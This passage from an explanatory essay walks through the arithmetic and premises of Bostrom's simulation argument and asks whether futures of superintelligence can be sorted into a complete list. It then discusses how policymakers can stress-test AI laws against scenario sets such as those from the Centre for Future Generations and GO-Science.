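A mature civilization would have so much computing power that *N* could be enormous. Suppose *N* is a million. If 1% of civilizations reach maturity and 1% of those are interested, *f*ₚ*f*ᵢ*N* is 100, and about 99% of people like us are simulated. For simulated people not to be a majority, *f*ₚ*f*ᵢ can be at most one in a million, so at least one of the two fractions has to be 0.1% or less. A larger *N* would lower that limit. So either very few civilizations reach maturity, very few of those that do are interested, or nearly everyone like us is simulated.

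This is much better support for the number three than an author's failure to think of a fourth case, but the conclusion depends on several premises. The argument assumes that a computer can have experiences like ours and that mature civilizations would have the necessary computing power. We also have to accept that we should think of ourselves as random members of the group to get from the fraction of simulated people to our own chances of being simulated. "A Patch for the Simulation Argument" (Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki, 2011) fixed a gap in the arithmetic that the original used to compare the number of people in simulated and unsimulated histories.

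The three claims are also not a partition, since more than one can be true. Nor can we use them to count the kinds of future, because the first claim alone covers extinction by plague, endless collapse and permanent stagnation. Bostrom could show that his list was complete because he asked a narrow question about three quantities.

To establish a fixed number of outcomes for superintelligence, someone would have to name the features of the future that matter, show which combinations of them are possible, and explain why nobody should divide those combinations further. The last step is the hardest, because what counts as an important difference depends on what people value.

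A particular decision can limit how many categories of future are needed. Suppose a government has to choose between banning superintelligence and allowing it under licence. It needs only three categories: futures where the ban does better, futures where the licence does better and futures where they do equally well. These cover every possibility, and further detail wouldn't change the choice. But the number of categories depends on the decision, and the government still has to work out which futures belong in each category.

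### Planning with an incomplete list

People can plan well without a complete list of futures. The Centre for Future Generations recommends using its scenarios to stress-test policies, and GO-Science offers its own for similar use. For example, a proposed law that relies on AI companies to switch off a dangerous model might work in Big AI, where a few companies keep their best models to themselves. It would fail in an ending of Plateau where hackers remove the safeguards from a model that anyone can download, and copies spread across the internet. That one scenario is enough to reveal the law's weakness, however many other scenarios there are.

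Passing the test proves much less, because a law that works in all ten endings could still fail in an eleventh. Avin accepts that no tool can reliably predict the future of AI, but defends such exercises because they widen the range of futures people consider and so reduce surprises.

The probability assigned to "other" can also guide planning. A planner who thinks there is a 20% chance of something unlisted should spend part of the budget on things that help in many circumstances, such as food reserves, backup power and officials with the authority to act in an emergency nobody planned for, and not spend it all on defences that each work against one listed danger. Laws that are easy to repeal also help, because they let a government change course if it has misjudged the future.
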